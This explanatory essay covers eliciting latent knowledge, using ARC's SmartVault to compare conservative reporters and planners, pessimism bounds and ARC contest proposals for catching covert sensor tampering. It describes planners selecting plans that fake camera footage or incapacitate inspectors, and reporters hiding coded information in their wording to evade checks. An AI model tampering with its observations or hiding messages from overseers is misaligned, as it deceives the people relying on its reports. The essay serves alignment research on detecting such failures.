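# Conservative Reporters and Conservative Planners: Where to Put Caution When a Learned Model Scores Plans

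## How does a system plan against a learned model's reports?

Model-based planning is a way of building artificial agents in which engineers train a model to predict what will follow from a course of action. A search procedure then tries many courses of action on the model, and the agent carries out the one with the best predicted result. Chess programs work roughly like this, but use the rules of chess instead of a learned model. Outside board games, the model usually predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Sensors show only part of the world, so a wide search can find plans that produce good sensor readings but bad outcomes, most obviously by tampering with the camera.

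Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, ask where to put the caution that would stop such plans. A system could apply it when checking each plan, by rejecting doubtful ones, or earlier, when predicting outcomes and proposing plans. The choice depends on how the system's parts fit together, which researchers usually study using the example of an imaginary vault.

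### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced the vault. The owner of a diamond keeps it in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators (such as locks, motors and shutters) that can combine in complicated ways to stop even very sophisticated robbers. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI system works them.

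The core of that system is the predictor, a learned model that takes the camera's footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault could take, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault takes them. The planner, a search process built around the predictor, proposes action sequences and selects the one that scores best. Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing a brute-force search through the possible sequences, though a more realistic planner might use tree search with learned heuristics. They also let the vault commit to all its actions at once, whereas a real one would act, observe and plan again. They think neither simplification changes the basic difficulty.

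The scores initially come from people. Most action sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can watch a predicted video and judge whether the diamond looks safe. Engineers collect these judgements, train another model to predict them, and have the planner search for action sequences with predicted videos that this model scores highly.

Some high-scoring sequences will protect the diamond. Others may swap it for a fake, or feed the camera a false picture while a robber takes the real one. These also score well because the score depends only on the video, and the predictor is right that the video will show a diamond. Such tampering is covert when people cannot notice it.

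Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they do not want to rely on them. More sensors would help, but nobody can guarantee in advance that they will defeat a sufficiently sophisticated plan. They also consider it unstable for the owner to keep buying sensors to guard the diamond against the vault's own AI. A human inspector who visits the room is effectively another sensor, and the case that worries them most is one where the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself. The owner could also refuse to use any system that selects plans nobody can understand, but Christiano and colleagues worry that if such systems turn out to be very effective, somebody will have a strong economic incentive to build one anyway.

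The report's preferred remedy uses information that the predictor already has. To predict the footage correctly once a doctored camera stops showing the room, the predictor has to represent the doctoring somewhere in its internal state. This is the sense in which the report says the predictor "knows" about the tampering. The knowledge is latent because it affects the output without appearing in it. A reporter is a learned component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about what will really happen. In the simplest design it is a second "head", an extra set of output layers on the same network, so it shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening.

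### One planning cycle

Suppose the camera shows a robber at the outer gate. The planner proposes a plan, say a sequence of four hundred actuator commands. The predictor uses the footage and the commands to compute an internal state that represents how the next hour will go, then produces a video from that state. The video shows the diamond undisturbed on its pedestal.

The system then queries the reporter about whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and the reporter computes an answer from the internal state. The plan gets a high score if the video looks good and the answer is "yes", and a low score if the answer is "no", however good the video looks. Nobody has to understand how the tampering would have worked. The planner stores the score and moves on to the next candidate. Nothing happens in the building until the search ends, when the vault carries out the highest-scoring plan.

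Commenters on the forum post *Is ELK enough?* picture the planner in different ways. One describes the arrangement just given, in which the reporter grades plans and the simplest search is brute force. Another pictures the planner as a third head on the shared network. Human raters would consult the reporter about each proposed plan, and their ratings would train the planner. This commenter argues that a separate planner could settle on a bad plan that looks good to the predictor, because the predictor lacks the planner's information about how and why the plan was chosen.

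The questions put to the reporter are deliberately simple. In a reply to readers under the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra considers a robber who steals the diamond and hacks the camera with some complicated new technology. People might not understand the method even if the AI tried to explain it, but they would still understand that the diamond is no longer in the room, which is all the reporter has to convey. ARC sets aside borderline cases, such as a diamond whose atoms somebody replaces one at a time over many years.

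### Two reporters that fit the same data

Engineers can train a reporter only on questions whose answers they know. Christiano and colleagues propose scenarios in which a weak AI operates the vault, so that people can tell exactly what happened from the video and the actions. The weak AI may sometimes try to tamper with the sensors, but only in extremely obvious ways. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these easy cases will also do so when a much stronger planner proposes plans nobody can follow.

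Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the world. The human simulator reports what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the predicted sensor readings.

ARC illustrates the difference by supposing that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which, that can be used to calculate the probability of the unseen variables given the seen ones. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the one that holds the diamond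 and sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and calculates what the person's own net would conclude from them.

Training does not separate the direct translator from the human simulator. Let *s* be the predictor's internal state for some plan, *a* the plan's actions, and *v* the video, meaning the footage so far and its predicted continuation. The direct translator computes an answer *T(s)*, and the human simulator computes *H(a, v)*. A person labelled every training case after looking at *a* and *v*, so every label equals *H(a, v)*. The person was also right in every case, so if the predictor's internal state was accurate too, every label also equals *T(s)*. In that case, neither reporter makes any errors on the training set, and gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, could arrive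 at either.

That assumes flawless labels. If the person is wrong even once while the predictor is right, the label equals *H(a, v)* rather than *T(s)*, and training penalises the translator for being correct. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the flawless case, in which a million examples of a safe diamond with a good rating fit "good means safe" and "good means people think it is safe" equally well.

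The human simulator and the direct translator give different outputs once tampering becomes covert. *ELK prize results*, a 2022 Alignment Research Center post on a contest for solutions, compares two worlds with the same predicted video. The diamond is safe in one, but in the other somebody has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. When asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator outputs "yes" in both worlds because its inputs are the same, with as much confidence as a person would have after watching the video. The direct translator outputs "yes" in the safe world and "no" in the other.

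*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post, describes a "human simulator" as a reporter that does its own reasoning from the inputs, much as a person would, without using what the predictor has worked out. The post argues against taking the name to mean a machine that sets out to please or deceive, as it can suggest. Other reporters might reason in less human ways and have the same fault. They would answer every question that people can answer, but nothing in their training would equip them for harder ones.

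Christiano and colleagues take seriously the argument that the translator must be easier to learn, since the predictor has already done the hard work and the translator only looks up the result. They then judge it by a worst-case standard, under which a method fails if anyone can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, even an unlikely one. They adopt this standard because a method that works on systems of human ability might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another.

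The argument from simplicity fails for a large enough predictor, because the human simulator can then be simpler than the translator. Describing how a person reasons takes a fixed amount of detail, whatever the predictor looks like. Describing how to translate the predictor's internal concepts into human ones takes more detail as the predictor grows and its concepts move further from ours, say from rigid bodies to molecules to atoms to fields.

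Better training data has a related limit. A human operator could secretly devise tampering that fools the onlookers, then label the case correctly because the operator knows what happened. Christiano and colleagues imagine a hundred software flaws in the camera that a person might think of. The operator thinks of a few and exploits one, while the onlookers check a few others and see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the onlookers now makes errors in training, which is progress. But a reporter that checks for all hundred flaws makes none, even though it still uses human concepts to interpret the video and the actions. It would miss an attack that relies on some fact about transistors that no human knows.

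ARC's contest received 197 proposals, and ARC paid out $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. Its results post sorts the main families of proposals by the counterexample that defeats them. These counterexamples don't show that training is likely to produce a human simulator in practice. The 2021 report says it is plausible that simple training would yield an honest reporter, but that nobody can yet rule out a human simulator.

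### Why search makes rare errors matter

A reporter might also be neither of these pure types, but a decent translator that sometimes makes mistakes. Whether that is good enough depends on what the planner does with the mistakes.

Suppose the planner generates 1,000,000 candidate plans, of which 100 protect the diamond and 10,000 tamper covertly. The remaining 989,900 are bad in other ways, and the reporter rejects them all. It approves all 100 plans that protect the diamond and rejects 99% of the tampering plans, which leaves 100 tampering plans approved. Half of the 200 approved plans therefore lose the diamond.

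Over the full million plans, this reporter is right 99.99% of the time. An owner who drew one plan at random and ran it only if the reporter approved would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of running a tampering plan. A planner that checks all million plans and keeps those that pass faces a much higher risk. The reporter got its high accuracy from bad plans that were easy to reject, and once those are removed, the pool contains only the good plans it approved and the bad ones it wrongly approved.

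Raising the catch rate to 99.9% would leave 10 tampering plans among 110 approved ones, about 9%. A human simulator would approve all 10,000 tampering plans, since people cannot notice covert tampering, and 99% of its approved plans would be tampering plans. These shares are the chance of disaster if the planner picks at random from the approved plans. A planner that ranks plans by the reporter's confidence could do better or worse, depending on whether mistaken approvals have lower or higher confidence than sound ones.

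The ratio of 10,000 tampering plans to 100 protecting ones matters a great deal here, and no one has measured anything like it. There is some reason to expect tampering plans to be more common. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's announcement observes that controlling the observation is easier than controlling the rest of the world. According to another comment, reaching a tampered state stays about equally hard as tasks grow more sophisticated, while reaching the real goal gets harder. If that is right, good plans become rarer relative to tampering plans on the tasks where people would most want the planner's help.

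### Six plans for the vault

Arguments about caution are easier to check with specific plans. In each of the six examples below, a robber is trying to steal the diamond and the planner has a candidate plan.

| Plan | What the vault does | The diamond | The predicted video |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shuts a steel door | Stays in the vault | Diamond in place |
| B | Traps the robber by an actuator sequence that nobody can follow | Stays in the vault | Diamond in place |
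| C | Stops the robber by a kind of defence absent from training | Stays in the vault | Diamond in place |
| D | Covers the camera clumsily | Robber takes it | Visible interference |
| E | Slips a perfect picture before the camera between two frames | Robber takes it | Diamond in place |
| F | Builds a second machine | Second machine takes it | Diamond in place |

Plans A, B and C all work. Anyone can see why A does. B might end in an ordinary way, with a robber behind a locked door, but it gets there through hundreds of small actuator movements whose combined effect no person could work out. C may be easy to understand, but its novelty is a problem. For example, it might use quick-setting foam when every defence in the training data used doors and cages.

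Plan D is the sort of tampering that a weak AI might attempt during training. The thief in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* tapes a photograph of the diamond to the camera lens, which would fool the person watching if it were done well enough. Plan D is a clumsy version of this trick, with the photograph crooked and the tape visible.

Plan E comes from the Alignment Research Center's post on the contest. A robber puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. The robber repeats the attempt, starting at one second and taking half as long each time. By the tenth attempt, at about two thousandths of a second, the screen goes up entirely between two camera frames. The theft has barely changed since the ninth attempt. The direct translator still answers "no", but the human simulator switches from "no" to "yes".

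Plan F has a different fault, this time in the predictor. The plan's nearest source is a case in *Is ELK enough?* where a plan creates a "child AI" smarter than the predictor. The predictor cannot predict what the child will do, but it can predict that the sensors will show what they would have shown had the vault done nothing, much as a chess player can predict a loss to Magnus Carlsen without predicting his moves. A predictor built to save computation might then stop tracking the physical diamond. In Plan F, which simplifies this case, the predictor's internal state wrongly represents the second machine as harmless. The theft appears neither in the predicted video nor in the state that the reporter reads.

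### Where caution could enter

Caution can be built into the reporter. It could answer "unsure" as well as "yes" or "no", and the system could treat "unsure" as a refusal. This conservative reporter would approve a plan only when it was confident that the outcome would be good, and the predictor and planner would not change.

Caution could also go into the predictor and the planner. A conservative predictor would treat any plan outside the range where its predictions are reliable as bad, whatever video it might otherwise produce. A conservative planner would choose only among plans whose good results can be explained in an accepted way. For the vault, that might mean that the diamond appears on camera through the same mechanisms as in trusted cases. The Alignment Research Center developed this idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tests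 it on purpose-built datasets.

Caution in the reporter and caution in the planner are not independent. Goodhart's curse is the tendency of hard selection on an imperfect measure to pick out the measure's errors. A participant in the discussion under *Is ELK enough?* asks whether, if the reporter is conservative, the curse then applies to the predictor's own understanding of the situation.

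## What would a conservative reporter do?

The best argument for putting caution in the reporter is that the vault needs only one good plan. Suppose that, in the earlier example with a million candidates, a reporter answered "unsure" to all 10,000 tampering plans and to 99 of the 100 protecting ones. The vault could still carry out the remaining protecting plan and keep the diamond. A wrong "yes" is worse than a wrong "unsure" because the vault might then carry out a plan that loses the diamond.

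This kind of caution also leaves the predictor unchanged. Christiano and colleagues require any solution to run in about the same time as the original system and to predict about as well when it isn't asked a question. A reporter that abstains can meet both conditions because it changes which plans the system accepts, not what the system predicts. It also doesn't require an explanation of how a plan works. The actuator movements in Plan B can remain unexplained as long as the predictor's internal state shows where the diamond ends up.

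Refusing every plan is safe only if the vault has a safe fallback. If a robber is already inside, doing nothing may lose the diamond as surely as a bad plan would. The argument for abstaining is therefore strongest when a simple plan such as A, which shuts a steel door, is available and nearly as good as the cleverer ones.

### What "unsure" could mean

A reporter can be uncertain about what will happen, how to translate the predictor's internal state into human terms, or what the person labelling the case would say.

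Uncertainty about the world comes from the predictor. If the predictor assigns a 60% chance that a lock will hold, a direct translator reports 60%.

Doubt about translation can arise even when the predictor has no doubt about the physical facts. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think flu comes from miasma, a sort of bad air, but whose AI system models viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the system should answer that miasma was present, because the pattern people call miasma has a real cause. If somebody poisoned the guests, it should answer that there was no miasma. A reporter trained only on ordinary outbreaks might have no way to tell whether "miasma" covers poisoning. Christiano and colleagues would not count a mistake here as a clear failure, since the human idea of miasma is too vague to settle many cases.

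Doubt about the labeller is a separate case. In Plan D, the robber might tape up the photograph just well enough that a person would give the diamond a 60% chance of being safe. A human simulator would then output 60%, even though the predictor's state clearly shows that the diamond is gone.

Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules, to make the contrast exact. Their predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. Someone asks how likely a certain object is to be at a certain place and time. The direct translator adds up the predictor's probabilities for all the histories in which the matching pattern of cells is there at that time. The human simulator takes the block counts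 from each history, works out what probability a person who saw those counts would give, and averages the results. Both calculations produce a number between 0 and 1, so you can't tell from the number alone which one was used.

So a reporter might answer "unsure" at 60% because of any of these doubts, and each calls for a different remedy. Engineers could test the lock, collect labelled cases that settle what the disputed word means, or install a sharper camera. A sharper camera can backfire, because a perfect picture, as in Plan E, removes all the labeller's doubt without preventing the theft.

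Engineers can distinguish some sources of doubt by sampling. In a more detailed version of the set-up, the predictor draws one possible future at a time and the reporter answers questions about that future. If the reporter gives a confident "yes" in 600 of 1,000 futures and a confident "no" in the other 400, the doubt is about what will happen in the world. If the reporter is uncertain about a single future, the doubt is about the translation or the labeller, and drawing more futures will not show which.

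### Two rules for approval

The simplest rule is to approve a plan only when the reporter's confidence exceeds a threshold, which we can calculate from the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that the plan works, *G* the gain if it does and *L* the loss if it fails, both measured against the safe alternative. The expected gain is *pG − (1 − p)L*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *L/(G + L)*. If the loss is 99 times as large as the gain, the threshold is 99%. This calculation treats the reporter's confidence as the true value of *p*, which is risky when a wide search picked the plan.

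Another rule is to approve a plan only if several reporters all answer "yes". Christiano and colleagues suggest something close to this for a situation in which they were given a powerful AI system and had very little time to prepare. They would train many different reporting heads and treat an action as problematic if any head reported tampering. They would vary the training data, architectures, optimisation methods and regularisers, which are penalties that steer training towards, for example, simpler or faster reporters.

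They would heed a single head that disagrees with the rest because they think a head that does well in training and badly afterwards is most likely doing something like human simulation, and so misses the tampering that people would miss. If another head raises an alarm that no person would have raised, it is probably drawing on the predictor's internal state. They add that this argument fails once anyone trains the heads to raise alarms, or to disagree for the sake of diversity.

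In its strictest form, the rule approves a plan only if every reporter that fits the training data answers "yes". If the direct translator is one of those reporters, the system can never approve a plan to which the translator would answer "no", even if nobody knows which reporter is the translator. But too many reporters fit the data. One of them reproduces the training labels and answers "no" to everything else, so it would block every new plan. Engineers would have to exclude such reporters, perhaps by penalising complexity, without also excluding the translator. That may be hard, because in the worst case the translator is also very complicated.

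Requiring unanimity also rejects more good plans. If ten reporters each wrongly reject 5% of good plans, and their errors are independent, only about 60% of good plans get past all ten. Independent errors would greatly help to catch bad plans, though. Ten reporters that each missed 10% of tampering plans would together miss one in ten billion if their errors were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same ones. We should expect reporters trained on labels from the same people to share errors.

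Some forum participants doubt that a reporter could stay conservative and still answer new questions. Suppose a method always produces a reporter that answers "yes" only when "yes" is true, and that settles at least one case that people could not label. Engineers could add the new case to the training data and run the method again, repeating this until every case was settled. The method would then have determined how human concepts extend to situations that nobody has considered, apparently without being given any knowledge of human values. A commenter under *implications of automated ontology identification* asks why a reporter could not answer the easy questions and a small subset of the hard ones without improving indefinitely. The objection seems right, because the argument assumes that the method settles a new case in every round. A method might instead settle 500 new cases in the first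 round, 20 in the second and none in the third. The resulting reporter would be incomplete, but it could still answer 520 questions about the vault that people could not.

### The lower-bound guarantee

Caution can do better than a rule of thumb if the reporter supplies a valid bound on its own error. Let *r* be a plan's true value, *s* the estimate of that value and *u* an error bound, so that *s* and *r* differ by at most *u* for every plan. The lowest value a plan could have is then *s − u*. A cautious planner chooses the plan for which *s − u* is highest. Call the chosen plan *c* and the plan that is really best *b*. Then:

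*r(c) ≥ s(c) − u(c) ≥ s(b) − u(b) ≥ r(b) − 2u(b)*

The first inequality applies the error bound to the chosen plan. The second holds because the planner ranked *c* at least as high as *b*. The third applies the bound to the best plan, whose estimate can be too low by at most *u(b)*. So the cautious planner's choice falls short of the best plan by at most twice the uncertainty about the best plan. The other plans don't affect this limit, however many there are and however uncertain their estimates, provided their bounds are wide enough.

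Suppose the owner gives three of the vault's plans scores out of 100, counting damage to the building as well as what happens to the diamond.

| Plan | True value *r* | Estimate *s* | Bound *u* | *s − u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 5 | 65 |
| B | 90 | 85 | 12 | 73 |
| E | 0 | 95 | 97 | −2 |

A planner that used only the estimates would choose E and lose the diamond. The cautious planner chooses B, which is worth 90, above the guaranteed minimum of 90 − 24 = 66. Caution can also lead to a worse choice. If the bound for B were 25, its lowest possible value would be 60, and the planner would choose A instead and give up 20 points.

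Now suppose that the bound for E is 5 instead of 97. Its *s − u* becomes 90, so the planner chooses it and gets nothing, although the bounds for A and B are still correct. The bound *u* must hold for the plans that the search finds. A bound that fails for one plan in a million gives little protection when the planner checks a million plans, because a plan with a large overestimate and a small bound rises to the top of the ranking.

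The published form of the result comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from a fixed set of recorded data, without trying anything new. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved it for decisions that unfold over many steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the value of every action in every situation, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and picks the action with the highest remaining value. The penalty must, with high probability, be at least as large as the estimation error for all situations, actions and steps at once. When it is, the agent falls short of the best policy by at most twice the total penalty expected along that policy's path. Jin, Yang and Wang also showed that, for problems with a certain linear structure, no method could do much better with the same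 data.

Jin and colleagues use a set of options with noisy rewards to show the danger of choosing greedily. For example, suppose the data contain 100 trials of an option worth 1 and a single trial of each of 1,000 worthless options, and the noise in each trial has a standard deviation of 1. The luckiest worthless option will typically score about 3.2, so a greedy agent picks it. The standard error, which measures the likely error in an average, is 1 for that option and 0.1 for the good one. If the agent subtracts four standard errors from every score, the lucky option falls to about −0.8 and the good one to about 0.6, so the agent picks the good one.

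The chance that any of these 1,001 estimates is off by more than four standard errors is about 6%. With a million options, about 63 estimates would be off by that much, and the agent would have to subtract about 5.5 standard errors to reduce the chance of any larger error to 4%. A wider search therefore needs a larger penalty, but only slightly larger if the errors are random noise of a known size.

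Jin and colleagues allow the data to cover some situations poorly, but they assume that the recorded outcomes come from the same task the agent will face. The vault's labels record what people concluded from the video, which matches what happened only when people were right. Under covert tampering, more of these labels would reduce the apparent uncertainty but not the error, so a bound calculated from them would not be valid for a human simulator.

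### What ARC asks of a reporter

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets a more modest standard than a guarantee about true values. Its call for proposals describes the goal as honest answers to straightforward questions whose right answer is unambiguous and known by the model. Christiano and colleagues state more exactly that the reporter must not give an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another answer.

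To prove that a reporter fails, a critic must show that the model understands the question, that the answer is plainly wrong, and that the model knows it is wrong. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs of it. For example, the location of the diamond has observable effects that people roughly understand. If the model predicts well because something in its computation tracks that location, they would take this as strong evidence that the model knows where the diamond is. The failure is clearest when the model correctly predicts an event's consequences but the reporter denies that the event happened.

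This standard can be stricter or looser than conservatism. A reporter that always answers "unsure" never approves a theft, but it would presumably fail ARC's standard whenever the predictor's latent knowledge included the answer, because "unsure" would then be worse than a plain "yes" or "no". A confident but false "yes", however, can meet the standard if the predictor was also wrong.

The standard is harder to apply when the reporter answers with probabilities. Christiano and colleagues ask whether a reporter that gave the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room answered worse than one that gave it 90%, if the diamond does stay. Unlikely things happen, so the outcome alone does not make the 10% answer unambiguously wrong. Asking about one sampled future at a time largely avoids this problem, because in any given future the diamond is either in the room or not.

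### The six plans under an ideal reporter

Suppose training has somehow produced a direct translator that translates the predictor's state exactly and abstains whenever that state leaves the answer uncertain. The only remaining uncertainty is then about the world. The translator would answer the question of whether the diamond will stay safely in the vault as follows.

| Plan | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
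| A | Yes | The state shows the diamond safe behind a steel door |
| B | Yes | The state shows the diamond safe, though nobody can follow the plan |
| C | Yes or unsure | The answer depends on how well the predictor can predict the new defence |
| D | No | The state shows the robber taking the diamond |
| E | No | The state shows the same theft behind a perfect picture |
| F | Yes, wrongly | The state shows the second machine as harmless |

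The main attraction of this design is that the system can use Plan B, which no person could have checked. The verdict on Plan C depends on the predictor. The predictor may have learned enough about quick-setting foam from other settings to predict that the robber will be stuck, and then the answer is "yes" even though the reporter's training cases contained only doors and cages. If the predictor gives the foam a 60% chance of holding, the answer is "unsure" and the plan goes unused, though it would have worked. With several imperfect reporters under the unanimity rule, Plan C could also be rejected because the reporters might disagree about how to translate a situation so unlike their training cases.

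The vault accepts Plan F, and this still meets ARC's standard, because the predictor's state does not represent that the second machine will take the diamond. Raising the confidence threshold would not help, because that state contains no uncertainty for the reporter to express. If it had represented the second machine as unpredictable, the reporter would have answered "unsure" and the vault would have rejected the plan.

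## Why does abstaining fail if the reporter predicts human judgment?

If training produces a human simulator instead of a direct translator, abstaining fails when it is most needed. A human simulator abstains only when a person who saw the plan and the predicted video would be unsure, and covert tampering gives that person no new reason for doubt. The simulator is therefore as confident about a plan that tampers covertly as about a working plan that looks the same, and the system approves both, no matter how high a probability the predictor assigns to losing the diamond.

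### A trusting person and a suspicious one

Suppose a person thinks that 1 plan in 1,000 tampers with the camera, and that tampering leaves a clean picture half the time. To keep the sum simple, suppose they also think that every other plan keeps the diamond safe and leaves a clean picture. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of tampering once the person has seen a clean picture:

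*(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ 0.0005*

After seeing the video, the person is about 99.95% confident that the diamond is safe, up from 99.9% before. Suppose the predictor gives a 99% chance that the diamond is gone under Plan E, which puts a perfect picture in front of the camera. A direct translator would give the diamond a 1% chance of being safe. The human simulator gives it the person's 99.95%, which is well above the 99% threshold that suits a loss 99 times as large as the gain. The tampering has slightly raised the simulator's estimate.

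This person's estimate might be right for ordinary plans and badly wrong for plans found by a wide search. Of the million candidate plans in the earlier example, 10,000 tampered covertly and 100 protected the diamond. Anyone who knew those figures would give a clean-looking plan a 99% chance of tampering. So we might want a more suspicious person to supply the judgements.

Suppose a person thinks any plan they cannot follow has a 30% chance of involving perfect tampering, which always leaves a clean picture. Seeing a clean picture leaves their confidence at 70%, because they expect one either way. A simulator of this person refuses Plan E, but it also refuses Plan B, which works by actuator movements that nobody can follow. The table gives each reporter's confidence that the diamond is safe, assuming the predictor is 99.5% sure that Plans A and B work.

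| Plan | Direct translator | Simulator of the trusting person | Simulator of the suspicious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a steel door | 99.5% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| B, works but nobody can follow it | 99.5% | 99.95% | 70% |
| E, covert tampering | 1% | 99.95% | 70% |

No threshold separates B from E in either of the last two columns. A threshold of 99% accepts both plans under the trusting person's simulator and refuses both under the suspicious person's. A threshold of 60% accepts both plans under either simulator. No other rule that uses only the simulator's output can separate them either, because each simulator gives both plans the same number. The lower-bound guarantee does not help, because it needs a wide error bound for E, and the simulator has no information from which to calculate one.

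This dilemma follows from the definitions of a human simulator and of covert tampering, not from experiments. It applies in full only when two plans look exactly alike to the person. In practice, people might have partial clues, such as distrusting plans that move something near the camera more than plans that only operate the doors. A simulator of such people would refuse more tampering plans than good ones. But a planner that searches for approved plans will tend to find tampering that avoids whatever people distrust. Without such clues, the suspicious person's simulator leaves the vault with plans like A, and the loss depends on how much better B would have been.

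### Repairs that a simulator can survive

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest drew many proposals for telling simulators and translators apart. Most of ARC's counterexamples start from the worst-case assumption that the simulator is simpler and faster than the translator. Several of the proposals fail given little more than this assumption.

Some proposals train many reporters on different data, or from different random starting points, and keep those that agree with the rest. ARC objects that this can help only if some of the reporters are already direct translators, and that getting even one would be most of the benefit. Ten simulators of the trusting person would all give Plan E 99.95%, so their agreement would add nothing. With nine simulators and one translator, selecting by agreement would discard the translator. The rule that rejects a plan if any single reporter scores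 it low would keep the translator's low score, but it too works only if there is a translator among the reporters.

Contestants also tried to create the missing translators by showing each reporter a random part of the predictor's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Some parts might contain enough information to work out what happened but not what a person would think. ARC replies that the simulator may need far fewer activations than the translator, in which case nearly every part that is enough to translate is also enough to simulate.

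Only the translator distinguishes between two worlds with the same video, so another repair is to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. A simulator can earn this reward by using the state as a random seed, an arbitrary number used to make a random choice. It works out which situations the person would think possible and uses the seed to pick one in proportion to its probability.

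For the suspicious person, such a reporter might answer "tampering" whenever a certain digit in the predictor's state is 0, 1 or 2, and "safe" otherwise. Its answers vary with the state but are unrelated to the diamond. It approves about 70% of plans like E and refuses about 30% of plans like B. A planner that tried slight variations of E would need fewer than two attempts on average to get one approved. ARC had already published this counterexample, so it gave the best proposals of this kind an honourable mention rather than a prize.

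Engineers could instead try to detect the simulator. A reporter that imitates a person must contain some model of how people reason, so a second network might be able to use the reporter's activations to predict other things about people, such as how unsure they would be. This can fail if the simulator's internal workings are scrambled so that nobody can easily adapt its model of people to other tasks. Scrambling adds some complexity, but the scrambled simulator is still simpler than a sufficiently complicated translator.

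Masking parts of the input is meant to make the person's answer harder to simulate. Suppose the video sometimes contains a clue that would reveal the theft, and engineers randomly hide that part of the video from the reporter. To predict the person's answer, a simulator has to work out whether the clue was there, which seems to require working out what happened. ARC responds with a modified simulator that makes its best guess about the missing parts. It also assumes that the person was confident enough to label the case, since engineers leave doubtful cases out of the training set.

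That last detail weakens the case for recruiting suspicious people. If the training set contains only confident answers, a reporter can fit it perfectly by predicting what a person would answer if they were confident enough to answer. So even if a suspicious person would hesitate over Plan E, a reporter trained on their confident answers might still give an answer.

### Hidden sensors

More sensors would give people more evidence, and keeping some of them hidden may help. Engineers could install a second camera, not train the predictor to predict its footage, and show that footage only to the person who labels the cases. Tampering that doesn't show on the first camera might be obvious on the second. A reporter that imitated someone who had seen only the first camera's footage would then make errors in training.

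A better simulator avoids those errors by predicting what both cameras will show and then what a person would conclude from both. This doesn't have to take much more computation than predicting one camera. The system might detect the second camera, or infer where it is from the engineers' past habits. Even if it isn't certain that the camera exists, it can estimate what such a camera would show and allow for the person having seen it. The planner then gets the best scores for plans that would fool a person who sees the footage from both cameras.

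Engineers might keep the camera secret by training only on data from before it was installed, with no record of their earlier choices. This precaution seems sound, and it would let them check independently whether some other method works. But each time they change the system based on what the camera shows, they leak some information about the camera, much as a student who resits the same exam learns the questions.

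A broader version trains a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of its type and position. Engineers would place sensors at random to collect the training data, then ask the model about thousands of sensors that they never installed. But every description in the training data belonged to a real sensor. If the model can infer that no sensor exists at the described position, the description becomes evidence that something odd has happened, and the prediction may be useless. Even a sensible prediction may not help, because if the vault's plan includes finding and doctoring every sensor in the room, the correct prediction for an extra sensor is the doctored reading.

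People could also wait until the plan has finished and ask another AI system to design an experiment that would expose any tampering. That system might propose an experiment that itself tampers with the sensors, creating the evidence it was supposed to find. People could count only short experiments as evidence, since exposing existing tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch. But a thorough plan could make its tampering slow to undo. If undoing it took 200 steps and fresh tampering took 110, the plans with the most thorough tampering would look safest.

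### Counterexamples that need more pessimism

ARC gave prizes to proposals that survived all the counterexamples it had listed by then. To defeat these proposals, it had to describe a less favourable situation, and in some cases it says explicitly that this requires a further pessimistic assumption.

Many prizewinners improved on the reward for varied answers by rewarding useful ones. They proposed training a second AI system to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter when the guesses were good. A reporter that uses the state only as a random seed no longer earns the reward if the second system lacks the computing power to recover the seed from the answers.

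But a simulator could hide information in its wording, for instance by switching between "the diamond is safe" and "yes, it is safe" according to a code. ARC thinks that such channels are nearly always available, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals defeated by them. Better versions allow only a few possible answers and check that the answers are consistent. The simulator then has to encode its message in the choice of a consistent story about the world. It could vary facts that no other answer depends on, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Engineers could avoid such irrelevant questions, but the video also leaves open whether tampering is occurring, so a simulator could use its answer to that question to carry part of the code. This encoding might be too hard to compute, and ARC calls the claim that it is feasible a substantive additional assumption.

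Another proposal is to compress the predictor's state until it holds enough information to answer questions but not enough to reconstruct the video, which a reporter would need in order to simulate human judgment. In the counterexample, the compressor itself calculates what a person would believe and stores those beliefs as efficiently as possible. The simplest method, listing every possible world, is infeasible in practice, and ARC grants that the existence of an approximation that takes little compute is again an extra pessimistic assumption.

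Engineers could require continuity by penalising a reporter for changing its answer a lot when the predictor's activations change only a little. This proposal builds on the series of attempts behind Plan E, in which the screen goes up in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, until the simulator's answer suddenly flips.

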